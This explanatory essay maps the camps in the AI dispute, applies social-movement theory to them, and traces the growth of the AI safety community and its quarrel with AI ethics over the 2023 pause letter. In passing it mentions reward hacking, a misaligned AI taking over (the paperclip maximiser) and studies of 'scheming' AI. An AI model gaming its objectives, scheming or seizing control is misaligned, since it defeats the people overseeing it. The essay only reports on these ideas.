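# Factions and counter-movements around AI risk and AI acceleration

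## The camps in the AI dispute and the tools for studying them

Artificial intelligence (AI) became a subject of organised political conflict in the years after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Researchers had long argued, mostly among themselves, about whether machines more capable than people would be dangerous. In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in developing the most advanced systems, which soon drew several kinds of critics. By the end of 2026 the dispute had spread to street protests, congressional elections and local votes on data centers, the large buildings that house the computers AI runs on.

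A camp is a loose set of people and organisations that share a position on AI. Most camps contain factions, which differ from the rest of the camp on goals, tactics or allies. Accelerationists want faster AI development with few restraints. (The violent far right uses the same word for something unrelated.) The AI safety camp works chiefly to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI, including existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects. The AI ethics camp works chiefly on harms that people already suffer, such as biased software, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. Many members of the public have more recently come to object to AI companies' power or to their own electricity bills, with little interest in what future AI might do.

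### Two maps of the dispute

Two guides from the autumn of 2026 try to sort these people into camps. The simpler one, eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), is an article from the news agency AFP that the South African broadcaster ran in September. It describes three groups. The "doomers" include Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and co-founded its rival Anthropic because he thought OpenAI took the dangers too lightly; the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio; Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute organised the 2023 pause letter; and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity. The accelerationists are the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, Garry Tan of the startup incubator Y Combinator and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The third group is a cautious middle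 of large companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and present-day OpenAI, which talk about safety while they keep building AI.

The other map is *The AI factions* by Gage (2026), director of the Higher Ground Institute, a US nonprofit. Gage counts six groups and traces their money. She calls the groups factions, though most are camps in the sense above.

| Gage's group | Position and supporters | Nearest group in the eNCA guide |
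|---|---|---|
| Tech Right | AI means abundance, and regulation protects incumbents and helps China; money from venture capitalists and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Accelerationists |
| AI Safety | Advanced AI could be catastrophic, so the leading laboratories need binding rules now; money largely from Anthropic | Doomers |
| AI Ethics | Bias and discrimination are the pressing dangers; influence but no election spending | None |
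| AI Populists | The trouble lies in who controls AI; tech workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | None |
| MAGA Populists | Voters from Donald Trump's base who distrust big technology companies and data centers | None |
| Pragmatists | People who shape the text of bills and stay out of campaigns | Loosely, the cautious middle |

The eNCA guide places everyone on one line from stop to go. A newcomer can learn it in a minute, but it groups people who disagree about nearly everything practical. Amodei runs Anthropic, which builds the systems being debated, while Yudkowsky and his research institute, MIRI, want all such work shut down. An earlier edition of Gage's map, *The AI Factions*, treats this as the main split inside AI safety and describes Anthropic as "hypocrite to some, best hope to others". The accelerationist end has the same problem. The guide puts the computer scientist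 Yann LeCun there because he considers the warnings overblown, which is a judgement about the technology. Andreessen and his allies also oppose regulation and fund campaigns against it. Someone could hold LeCun's view and still want strict rules on facial recognition.

The cautious middle is also less united than it looks, at least in OpenAI's case, because people from the company have financed three of Gage's six groups. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to the Tech Right's election network. OpenAI employees, along with staff of Anthropic and the trading firm Jane Street, are behind Dream NYC, a political committee that Gage lists as an ally of AI Safety. The largest single donor to Guardrails Alliance, one of the AI Populists' committees, was another OpenAI employee, who had given $200,000 by the time of Gage's earlier edition. These donations make it harder to explain the camps by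 their members' material interests.

The eNCA guide's omissions are more serious than where it draws its lines. It has no AI ethics camp, and it mentions opponents of data centers only as a difficulty for Nvidia's customers. Earlier maps included at least the ethics camp. In September 2023, Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* distinguished between people concerned with far-future risks, people alarmed by the chatbots and fake videos of the time, and people motivated by revenue or national security. The populists are the new camp in 2026. When Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) mapped the dispute in the week after the pause letter, one could still treat it as a disagreement within one industry.

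Like Gage, Qureshi (2026), in a podcast interview with the writer Jasmine Sun, describes a populist sentiment about AI in the United States, expressed mostly in protests and votes against data centers. But the populist category fits awkwardly with Gage's other five. Gage says that every other faction answers the question "what is AI?", while the populists start from "who has power?" A union member could answer both questions, believing that superhuman AI could kill everyone and also that a handful of billionaires should not own it, and the scheme has no rule for placing that person.

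AI Safety and the MAGA Populists also overlap. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* quotes Peyton Hornberger of the Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit that urges caution, on the "two big buckets" of concern in the growing AI-sceptic movement. These are acute harms, such as chatbots that worsen a child's mental health crisis, and existential and long-term risks. A campaigner who is concerned about both fits into either group.

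### Who draws the maps and who coins the names

The Higher Ground Institute belongs to the progressive wing of US politics and is the nonprofit affiliate of Higher Ground Labs, which invests in campaign technology for Democrats. Gage describes the AI Populists as the progressive movement's "accountability wing" arriving in AI politics and tells readers to expect many more groups to join them, perhaps also as an invitation. Her account of who paid whom rests largely on Federal Election Commission filings, so readers can rely on it regardless of politics. She is also careful when it weakens her own side's case. The populists did well in the 2026 elections, but Democrats made large gains that year, and Gage warns that the effect of the money can't easily be separated from the effect of that wave. The borders she draws between the groups and the warmth of her descriptions deserve more suspicion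 than her figures.

Most of the names are also suspect, because opponents coined or spread many of them. "Doomer" and "decel" (short for decelerationist) are mostly hostile words for people who fear catastrophe or want AI slowed, and many of those people dislike them. According to eNCA, accelerationists also call their opponents a well-financed doomsday "cult" or a front for companies that want regulation to crush their rivals. "Booster" is unflattering too. "Accelerationist" is one of the few labels people willingly adopt, especially in effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement for faster AI that appeared in 2022. Friendly names mislead too. A public tracker of election money sorts committees into "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety", and Gage objects that the second heading groups Anthropic's allies with populists who want to make AI-industry money toxic.

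The camps also use common words differently. In Gage's glossary, "safety" means protection from extinction to the AI safety camp, from discrimination to the ethics camp, and from harm to children to the MAGA camp, while the Tech Right sees the word as cover for companies that want to capture their regulators. "Accountability" can mean technical tests of a model or antitrust suits and subpoenas, so two politicians who both promise safe, accountable AI may be promising entirely different things.

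### Movements and collective identities

Sociologists who study protest have concepts that do not depend on anyone's preferred names. They define a social movement as sustained collective action, partly outside official channels, to bring about or resist change. PauseAI, whose volunteers have demonstrated for a halt to advanced AI since 2023, clearly fits this definition.

Many of the other actors in the dispute are not social movements. Goldstone (2004) observed that scholars have most often described movements as the work of challengers, people outside the polity who cannot pursue their goals through institutions. Amodei and Andreessen are hardly outsiders in this sense. A venture capital firm that lobbies Congress is an interest group. A super PAC, a US committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections independently of candidates, can consist of a few donors and a bank account.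 Either may belong to the same camp as a movement, and may fund one, without being one. A useful test for a movement is whether people with no salary at stake take part repeatedly and act outside official procedures. The distinction also matters within a camp, because a movement may have a radical wing that helps or harms its moderates, which sociologists call the radical flank effect.

People seldom stay active in a movement because of its arguments alone. In *Collective Identity and Social Movements* (2001), Francesca Polletta and James Jasper defined collective identity as an individual's cognitive, moral and emotional connection with a broader community, category, practice or institution. It is a shared sense of who "we" are, including who "we" are not. They distinguished it from interest, or what someone stands to gain, and from ideology, or what someone believes. Identity also brings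 warm feelings towards fellow members. Users of the social network X who added "e/acc" to their display names showed which side they were on, though doing so earned them no money and proved no claim.

Verta Taylor and Nancy Whittier had earlier divided the idea into three parts that a researcher can look for, in a 1992 study of lesbian feminist communities in the United States. Boundaries are the marks a group uses to set itself apart from others. Consciousness is the shared interpretation through which members come to see their situation and interests as common. Negotiation covers the symbols and everyday acts members use to resist how others define them.

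Boundaries, consciousness and negotiation all appear in the AI dispute. The quarrel over the pause letter drew a boundary. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas recount that some of the most deeply felt criticism came from researchers who were themselves trying to reduce AI's risks to society, and who thought the letter gave too much attention to speculative dangers and too little to existing harms. The two communities overlapped, but the quarrel led a wide audience to think of them as separate. The AI Populists' claim that higher electricity bills, lost jobs and surveillance are all one problem of concentrated power is an example of consciousness, and a person who accepts it gains allies among people with quite different complaints. Negotiation occurs when a researcher protests at the word "doomer" or adopts it as a joke.

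Identity is not a useful explanation if every stubborn disagreement counts as proof of it. Better evidence would be cases in which identity and belief conflict, where people reject a proposal they agree with because of who made it, or stay loyal to a group after its position has changed.

### Frames and boundary-work

A frame is an account that explains what the problem is, what should be done and why people should act. In 1988, David Snow and Robert Benford named these tasks diagnostic, prognostic and motivational framing. The pause letter does all three. Its diagnosis was that laboratories were racing to build systems that nobody could reliably control. Its prognosis, or remedy, was a pause of at least six months, and its motivation was the assurance that society had held back other dangerous technologies and could do it again. In the Tech Right's opposing frame, the problem is state regulation,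 because it entrenches big companies and helps China. The remedy is one federal law that overrides the states, and the reason to act is the abundance that people stand to lose.

Keeping the parts separate is useful because camps often agree on one and disagree on another. Anthropic and MIRI share much of a diagnosis but have incompatible remedies. Opponents of data centers can share a remedy while differing in their diagnoses. Progressives who worry about concentrated wealth, conservatives who distrust big technology companies and homeowners who worry about their bills can all vote against the same building. Their coalition is broad on that issue but may not hold on what to do about AI in general.

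*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) has the widest evidence on how people frame AI. It combines a computer analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts with interviews of 57 AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, before and after the surge of public interest. It found that people disagree about three things: how AI is made (by design from the top down, or by scaling up systems whose abilities then emerge), what kind of thing it is (a passive tool, or something closer to a mind), and how people should use it, especially whether to slow down or speed up. The pace of development, which the eNCA guide treats as the whole dispute, is therefore only part of one of these debates. Someone who thinks of AI as a tool will probably find talk of its escaping control silly, and arguments about pauses won't address the underlying disagreement about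 what AI is.

Anthis and colleagues also point out that nuanced positions are hard to promote when people default to particular frames. That may be part of why journalists keep dividing the dispute into two poles and a middle. However, the data cover only 2018 to 2024 and the interviews were with professionals, so the study offers little evidence about people who encountered the issue through a planning notice.

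Boundary-work is narrower than framing. Thomas Gieryn introduced the term in 1983 for how scientists separate science from what they want to exclude, and he noticed that they draw the line differently depending on the occasion. The Victorian physicist John Tyndall emphasized the practical usefulness of science when competing with religion and its theoretical depth when competing with engineers. According to Gieryn, scientists may do this to extend their authority into areas that others control, to drive out competitors by calling them amateurs or frauds, or to protect their independence by blaming others for bad consequences.

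In the AI dispute, calling a group a "cult" is a form of expulsion, because it implies that the group's arguments need no rebuttal. The eNCA guide does this more subtly when it describes Yudkowsky, and nobody else, as "self-taught". Blame-shifting is harder to spot. An example would be a laboratory that claims authority over how dangerous its models are, then blames any harm on customers who misuse them. Boundary-work differs in audience from the boundaries in Taylor and Whittier's scheme, which define a group for its own members. It is meant to persuade editors, funders and legislators that they may ignore certain people.

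### When a counter-movement forms

A counter-movement mobilises against the claims of another movement. *Kontrahnutí v perspektivách sociologie sociálních hnutí* (Vidomus 2011), a Czech review of the field, traces interest in counter-movements to the 1970s and 1980s, when opposition to the reform movements of the preceding years intensified. The best-known account of their origins is by David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg, who drew heavily on the American conflict over abortion. They argued in 1996 that a counter-movement is likely to arise when the first movement shows signs of success, its goals threaten the interests of some part of the population, and political allies are available to the opposition.

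Success here means something opponents could see at the time, such as a bill with a chance of passing, a government repeating the movement's warnings, or a company changing its plans. The best evidence is a dated success followed by a new organisation whose founders cite that success as their reason for starting it. The condition fails if the opposition came first, which may have happened in AI, since e/acc appeared in 2022 and the pause letter in 2023. A defender of the theory could reply that AI safety had already succeeded in quieter ways, by winning donors and influence inside laboratories, but would need proof that the founders of e/acc knew about these successes and were bothered by them.

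Showing that interests were under threat requires identifying the people who would lose money, work or standing if the movement won, and then finding them in the opposition in unusual numbers. eNCA's remark that accelerationists make their fortunes on the technology's success is suggestive, but many people with a stake never mobilise. Construction unions want the jobs that data centers bring, and Gage reports that they resist talk of a moratorium, but their resistance inside the labour movement is not yet a movement of their own. An opposition made up largely of enthusiasts who own no shares and work in other trades would be evidence against the condition.

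Allies leave the clearest records, in votes, executive orders, appointments and meetings. An ally has to have been available when the opposition organised, because a politician who joined later did not help it form. Meyer and Staggenborg also expected counter-movements to do well where several authorities share power, since the side that loses in one place can try another. US policy on AI fits this pattern. In July 2025 the accelerationists lost in the Senate, which voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, but they still had an ally in the White House. That December, as Gage recounts, an executive order created a task force to sue states over their AI laws.

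One weakness of the scheme is that once a counter-movement exists, a determined researcher can nearly always find some earlier success, some threatened interest and some friendly politician. Testing whether these conditions matter requires comparison with times and places where one of them was missing. If they do matter, organised opposition to AI safety should have been rare when safety ideas had little influence on governments or companies, and it should have grown along with that influence.

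The theory also tempts people to imagine two matched armies. *Growth and Decline of Opposing Movements* (2021), *Growth and Decline of Opposing Movements*

A comparison of 26 gun control and 29 gun rights groups in the United States found that both sides grew during policy fights and after shocking events, but the side with steadier revenue kept its growth for longer and depended far less on moments of public attention.

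More than one side of the AI dispute has steady funding. Technology fortunes fund the Tech Right and Anthropic funds much of AI Safety, while Gage puts money from outside the industry at under 2 per cent of the total. If the gun study is a guide, the populists, who have the most voters and the least reliable income, are most at risk of fading between crises.

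## How AI safety became a community

The AI safety camp now has steady funding, but it began as a few people with a shared worry and no institutions. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) traces that worry to a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that more capable machines might come to dominate people. Wiener had many readers, but a community that worked on the problem together and recruited others to it formed only later, mostly online.

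### From mailing lists to institutes

In the 1990s, the Extropians mailing list brought together transhumanists, who hoped to use technology to escape the limits of the human body and mind, including death. Most of them looked forward to machines smarter than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote on the list. In 2000, Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute to help build such machines, but within a few years he decided that they would probably be disastrous unless somebody first worked out how to give them the right goals. The institute changed its purpose and later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) reports the view of Holly Elmore, founder of PauseAI's US branch, that MIRI never gave up on building such a machine and merely started to put safety first.

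In a 2003 paper, Bostrom illustrated the worry with an example that outsiders could remember, the paperclip maximiser. This machine's only goal is to make paperclips, and it uses up everything within reach, including people, without any ill will. In 2009, Yudkowsky opened LessWrong, a forum for people who wanted to reason better, chiefly by treating beliefs as probabilities and revising them as evidence came in. Its members became known as rationalists. Readers could come for the advice on clear thinking, or for Yudkowsky's long fan fiction *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, and encounter the argument about AI later. Many of today's most prominent researchers credit these writings with their decision to join the field, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*.

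The money came largely through effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. Philosophers at Oxford started it around the time LessWrong opened, and its early causes were malaria nets and deworming pills. Some of its leading thinkers then turned to longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority. On this view, if trillions of people might yet live, even a tiny cut in the risk of extinction can outweigh almost any good a donor could do today. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) argued at book length that AI posed such a risk. In 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded an AI safety center at the University of California, Berkeley, which gave the field a place in a leading computer science department.

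People in the network also helped create the companies they now worry about. Concern about safety played at least some part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Daniel Filan, one of McLean's interviewees, compared this to discovering that people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies.

Nobody keeps a membership list for AI safety, so the field's present size has to be judged from its institutions. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) still described it as a nascent research community with no conference of its own. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, named seven research institutes, two mentoring programmes, a conference, a workshop series and four funders, one of them a British government body. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, one of the mentoring programmes, grew about twentyfold in three years,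 and that its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's. The best-known funder, Coefficient Giving (until recently Open Philanthropy), has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. Applications are a better measure of interest than of size, and none of these figures covers the safety teams inside AI companies.

### What an epistemic culture is

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues from Princeton published the closest study of how this network holds together, *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. An epistemic culture is the set of practices by which a field produces knowledge and decides which claims to accept. The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina developed the idea by comparing particle physicists with molecular biologists, who are equally scientific but establish results in very different ways. People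 who share such practices and a set of values form an epistemic community. Calling AI safety an epistemic community does not imply that its claims are false. Ahmed and her colleagues asked how the community's moral convictions, such as a duty to future generations, became bound up with its factual claims, such as predictions of when AI will surpass people.

The researchers began in 2022 with the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, Ahmed said in the Overthink podcast episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*. The fund had suddenly given large sums to a community that Ahmed had known for years as tightly knit but marginal. The researchers then examined web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. A talk notice from Princeton CITP, the university's center for technology policy, lists a separate project on the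 daily work of alignment researchers, who try to make AI act according to human values. The *First Monday* study therefore draws mainly on what the community did in public.

### How the community recruits and teaches

The study first covers online community-building, which includes career advice and forums. The career organisation 80,000 Hours ranks the world's problems by importance (how much is at stake), tractability (how far extra work would help) and neglectedness (how few people are already working on them). AI safety scored well on all three. The organisation's job board then listed openings at OpenAI and Anthropic, and later at Microsoft and in the UK government. Newcomers who take this advice also learn to justify their choice of cause with comparisons and rough numbers. The same reasoning can count against AI safety. Ahmed pointed out to Overthink that the field has attracted so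 much money that the problem is no longer neglected.

Much of the recruiting happens at universities. *Are we cooked?* (2026), an account of a workshop run by the AI safety student groups at Harvard and MIT, describes students who show interest in a reading group and then attend an event surrounded by like-minded people. Ahmed found that such groups draw on a small canon: *Superintelligence*, Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and the books of William MacAskill, one of effective altruism's founders. Some insiders doubt that the students learn to evaluate what they read. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* warns that they may skim the texts and accept the conclusions without understanding the arguments. In *How I failed to form views on AI safety*, a computer science student admits to having feared the conclusion that AI risk did not matter. One student's account is weak evidence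 about thousands of recruits, but it shows how wanting to belong can interfere with the independent thinking that the community values.

People can also belong to a community without sharing all of its beliefs. Ahmed kept meeting people wearing effective altruist clothing who said they disagreed with some of the ideas but liked the community. This fits Polletta and Jasper's definition of collective identity as distinct from ideology.

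On the forums, a researcher can post an idea and get detailed criticism very quickly, without a referee. Newcomers see which posts win respect and copy them. The AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, formally requires writers to earn "significant trust" from existing members, usually by posting good work on LessWrong first. Transformer notes that a job in alignment is not enough. In Taylor and Whittier's terms, this is a boundary, because the group decides for itself who is competent.

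The second mechanism is forecasting, through which members learn to put numbers on their worries. They tell one another when they expect human-level AI and share their "p(doom)", or probability of catastrophe. A number is easier to compare and criticise than a vague fear, and some forecasts can eventually be scored. Forecasts also help with recruitment, because someone who expects human-level AI within five years has a reason to change jobs now. But forecasts depend heavily on who is asked. In April 2024 McLean noted that a survey with 1,714 respondents gave a median date of 2047, while the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold gave 2031 and 2032. The questions differed somewhat, and AI's rapid progress since then favours the earlier dates. Ahmed's complaint is about accountability, and she wants prominent figures to say publicly what will have been lost if they turn out to be wrong.

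Research papers brought in people who had not been interested in the philosophy. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) set out five engineering problems. These included reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted, and scalable oversight, or how to supervise work that people cannot check in full. A machine learning researcher could work on either problem without having any opinion on extinction. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) openly described the strategy behind such work, arguing that good datasets and benchmarks make research goals concrete and attract many researchers, and that whoever starts early can set precedents for the rest. Such papers also changed what counted as a good argument, since an experiment on a real system could now settle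 points that people had previously argued by analogy.

Many results never became conventional papers. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) observed in *Understanding AI alignment research* that researchers shared ideas across several media to move quickly, which made the field hard to understand for young people trying to enter it. That presumably made a well-connected mentor more valuable.

Prize competitions, the fourth mechanism, reach people with no contacts in the community. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Beckstead offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that bore on the fund's basic assumptions about AI, or that informed a panel of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests. Entrants learned which assumptions mattered and whom they had to persuade. When FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, the network lost one of its richest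 donors. Beckstead warned that the prizes would probably never be paid and pointed contestants to a similar contest run by another donor, Open Philanthropy. That contest drew 135 submissions in 2023.

These contests count against the view that the community is closed to criticism, because both funders offered money to people who could change their minds. Open Philanthropy also gave $75,000 to the organisers of a 2022 tournament in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts debated existential risks. The superforecasters came out much less worried about AI than the experts. Still, the funders chose the questions and the judges, so a critic who thought they were asking the wrong questions had little to gain by entering. The method was still in use in 2026, when *Lab leaks, black holes, and eggs* announced about $200,000 in prizes for ways of using AI to build reliable bodies of knowledge.

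Ahmed and her colleagues argue convincingly that the mechanisms reinforce one another. One person can read the canon, find a job through the board, post forecasts on a forum and enter a contest, and meet the same assumptions each time. But the study doesn't compare AI safety with other fields. Economists also have reading lists, job markets and prizes, and without knowing how other young fields behave, a reader can't tell whether AI safety is unusually inward-looking.

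The study's own setting was not neutral either. It appeared in a special issue edited by Burrell and Metcalf, who argued in *Naming power* (2024) that a small group of industrialists constrains what computer scientists can publish. Burrell said in a podcast interview, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), that the contributors had peer-reviewed one another's papers. That is an odd procedure for a critique of a community that reviews its own work, though it does not make the observations wrong.

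### What insiders say went wrong

McLean raised similar concerns with people inside the field in 17 interviews between March 2023 and February 2024. FAR AI, a safety research nonprofit, published the results, and its founder, Adam Gleave, was one of the interviewees. McLean chose people partly for their seniority and variety of opinion, and all of them at least somewhat accepted that AI is an existential risk. He warned that interviewees who didn't mention a view did not necessarily disagree with it, because not every topic came up in every interview.

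Eight of the 17 thought the field too insular, for different reasons. Two regretted that it had dismissed AI ethics so quickly. Two wanted more contact with universities, because work that appears only on forums gets less peer review. Two said that researchers with computing and mathematics backgrounds undervalue other disciplines. Gillian Hadfield gave the example of treating human values as a fixed list, whereas social scientists see norms as something people keep producing by interacting with each other. Two more disliked the jargon, which puts newcomers off and can sound like a cult's. Elmore suspected that the insularity was deliberate, and remembered people complaining that too many irrational newcomers were spoiling the fun.

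An even more common complaint, from nine people, was that the case for AI risk relied too much on long abstract arguments, especially Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's. Four thought that members deferred too much to a few leaders. Three said the movement had long underrated public opinion and government policy. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* raised this complaint again in 2026, faulting the movement for sounding the alarm before building a broad coalition.

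Yet the interviews are also evidence against a monoculture. Seven people accepted, to some degree, the standard story in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two rejected it. Seven expected the first human-level AI to resemble the language models of the time, while four expected something quite different. McLean had not expected so much disagreement. People in the community evidently disagree about what will happen even though they share readings, funders and friends. However, McLean's sample could not include anyone who had concluded that there was nothing to worry about.

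### Whether staying small and private was reasonable

*Whose Safety?* (2026) harshly criticizes AI safety as a closed community that grew up mainly outside universities, with its own terminology and goals. It also connects the community to eugenics through Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres's thesis about the "TESCREAL" bundle of transhumanist and related ideologies. The criticisms of how the field does research can be valid without that connection, and they deserve a separate answer.

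AI safety became a community partly because universities did not want the subject. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed it as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models, compared their suspicion to what people feel towards someone recruiting for a religion. Government funders also had little interest, so people understandably built their own institutions. Evan Hubinger made a related defence of MIRI's early theoretical work, telling McLean that theory was the best available option because researchers had no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on.

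Those conditions have mostly gone. Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. Harvard offers a course on it, and in *CS 2881r AI Safety Week 1 Introduction*, students Jay, Natalia and Atticus describe why they enrolled. Jay also helps run the university's AI safety student group, so the old network and the new courses have at least some people in common.

Speed is a better argument today. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the nonprofit Apollo Research, points out that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in AI. Peer review in computer science is also in poor shape, with overworked reviewers passing papers to ChatGPT. These problems justify preprints, which researchers throughout machine learning use and anyone can read, far more than they justify publishing only on a forum that most academics ignore.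 According to Krueger, safety researchers outside universities tell him they avoid ordinary venues because everyone they want to talk to already works with them, they don't know how to write such papers, and they are too busy. None of these reasons sounds like a considered strategy, and the first sounds insular.

According to McLean, groups such as MIRI withheld results because they feared helping companies build more capable AI and encouraging more investment in it. This is consistent with believing that such AI could kill everyone. The researcher Ajeya Cotra replied that secret work gets little outside feedback, and that secrecy suggests poor results, since a group with impressive ones would be tempted to share them. Her point about feedback is stronger, because a group that truly feared its discoveries would resist that temptation. McLean approached MIRI staff, but none was available to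 respond. The fear of advancing AI justifies withholding only findings that would help somebody build it, not views on how likely a catastrophe is, or why.

The community's habit of keeping to itself has hurt its research. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a neural network, ignore the established literature and reinvent its methods. Another group of researchers, quoted in the publication Transformer, compares studies of "scheming" AI with the ape language experiments of 50 years ago, whose scientists read too much into the animals' behavior. Most papers on scheming come from a small, overlapping set of authors who already expected dangerous AI soon. The critics want stricter standards of evidence because they take the danger seriously.

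*What holds AI safety together?* mapped who wrote with whom in 200 safety papers. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind published the most but collaborated less with outsiders than universities and nonprofits did. Across the whole network, institutions showed almost no preference for partners of their own type, scoring 0.087 on a scale where 0 means no preference and 1 means they work only with their own type. This is good news for the field, but the compilers chose the papers by hand to represent what practitioners regard as the canon, so the finding covers only how well insiders mix with each other, not whom the canon leaves out.

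Even the criticism comes from a small circle. Gleave and Krueger appear in both McLean's interviews and Transformer's article, and Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder. Coefficient Giving is hardly suppressing dissent when it funds such criticism, but the funding also suggests that few well-informed critics work entirely outside the network.

On balance, the defence holds up well for the years when nobody else would do the work, and for the few results that could be dangerous to publish. It is weaker now that governments listen. Jamie Bernardi, another of McLean's interviewees, worried that a major voice in AI policy depends on the judgement of so few people. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a code requiring researchers to share their materials publicly and let outsiders verify their claims. Ahmed wants funding and affiliations disclosed, as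 they are in research paid for by the tobacco industry. She told Hendrix that her colleagues had seen forum posts advising people not to mention a project's links to effective altruism. Those links could be disclosed in a sentence, without helping anyone build a dangerous AI system.

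## The split between AI ethics and AI safety

While AI safety was growing on forums and in institutes, other critics of the industry were collecting evidence of discrimination. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial face-analysis programs made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that an algorithm used in American health care referred too few Black patients for extra care. Researchers like these made up the AI ethics camp. From 2018 they had two peer-reviewed conferences of their own, while many AI safety researchers were still publishing on LessWrong.

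According to *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024), the AI ethics and AI safety camps both think that technology companies seldom take responsibility seriously, that governments need to set strong rules, and that today's design mistakes will be hard to reverse. But there was tension between the camps well before 2023. In a January 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh appealed to researchers to bridge near-term and long-term concerns about AI. The pause letter later turned this tension into a public quarrel.

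### The pause letter and its critics

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules for independent experts to audit. The institute also wanted new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks on synthetic media, liability for harm and public money for safety research. It counts 31,810 signatures on the letter.

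Two of the letter's footnotes caused particular offence. One cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, as evidence that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" could pose profound risks. The paper warned of risks such as biased training data and high energy use, but it also argued that a language model strings together likely sequences of words without reference to meaning, and that readers who see a mind behind the text are deceiving themselves. Gebru had lost her job at Google in a dispute over the paper, although the company maintained that she had resigned. The institute behind the letter held very different beliefs, and it used the paper to support a claim about machine intelligence that Gebru and her co-authors rejected.

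Mitchell told Reuters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*) that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have", and that the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, ran a foundation that was one of the institute's major donors. The four authors, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), replied jointly on 31 March in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the “AI pause” letter*. They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations and pointed out that they had themselves proposed watermarking. But they considered the talk of "powerful digital minds" hype and called longtermism a dangerous ideology that ignores actual harm. The harms they named were the exploitation of workers and theft of data, a flood of synthetic media that reproduces oppression, and the concentration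 of power in a few hands.

Their claim that the letter addressed none of these harms is overstated. The institute asked whether machines should flood information channels with propaganda, and wrote that such decisions must not fall to "unelected tech leaders", a phrase the four authors quoted with approval. But the letter did leave out discrimination, the artists whose work companies use to train AI, and the workers who filter disturbing material.

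The critics also had a good point about the proposed pause. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI Experiments* (2023) said that the pause would not affect systems already on the market, so it would do nothing for people those systems had harmed. Gebru and her co-authors wanted companies to disclose their training data and model designs and to answer for what their products generate. They also wanted the people AI affects most, including migrants, gig workers and artists, to have a say.

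The other footnote listed eugenics, human cloning and two other examples as technologies with "potentially catastrophic" effects that society had paused. Gebru and colleagues replied that eugenics was a real and harmful practice that continues today. The institute plainly meant to condemn eugenics, since it was listing things that society had been right to stop. But it was careless to describe the harm as merely potential, especially for an organisation with roots in transhumanism.

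Both sides were doing boundary-work in Gieryn's sense. The institute was extending its authority by listing "Stochastic Parrots" beside Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a book by its own president, Max Tegmark, which made two literatures look like one body of expert warning. Gebru and her co-authors rejected this grouping and tried to exclude the other side from serious debate, using words such as "fearmongering" and "fantasized". They described their paper as peer-reviewed, a credential that much AI safety writing lacked. They also argued that academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money should not make the decisions either.

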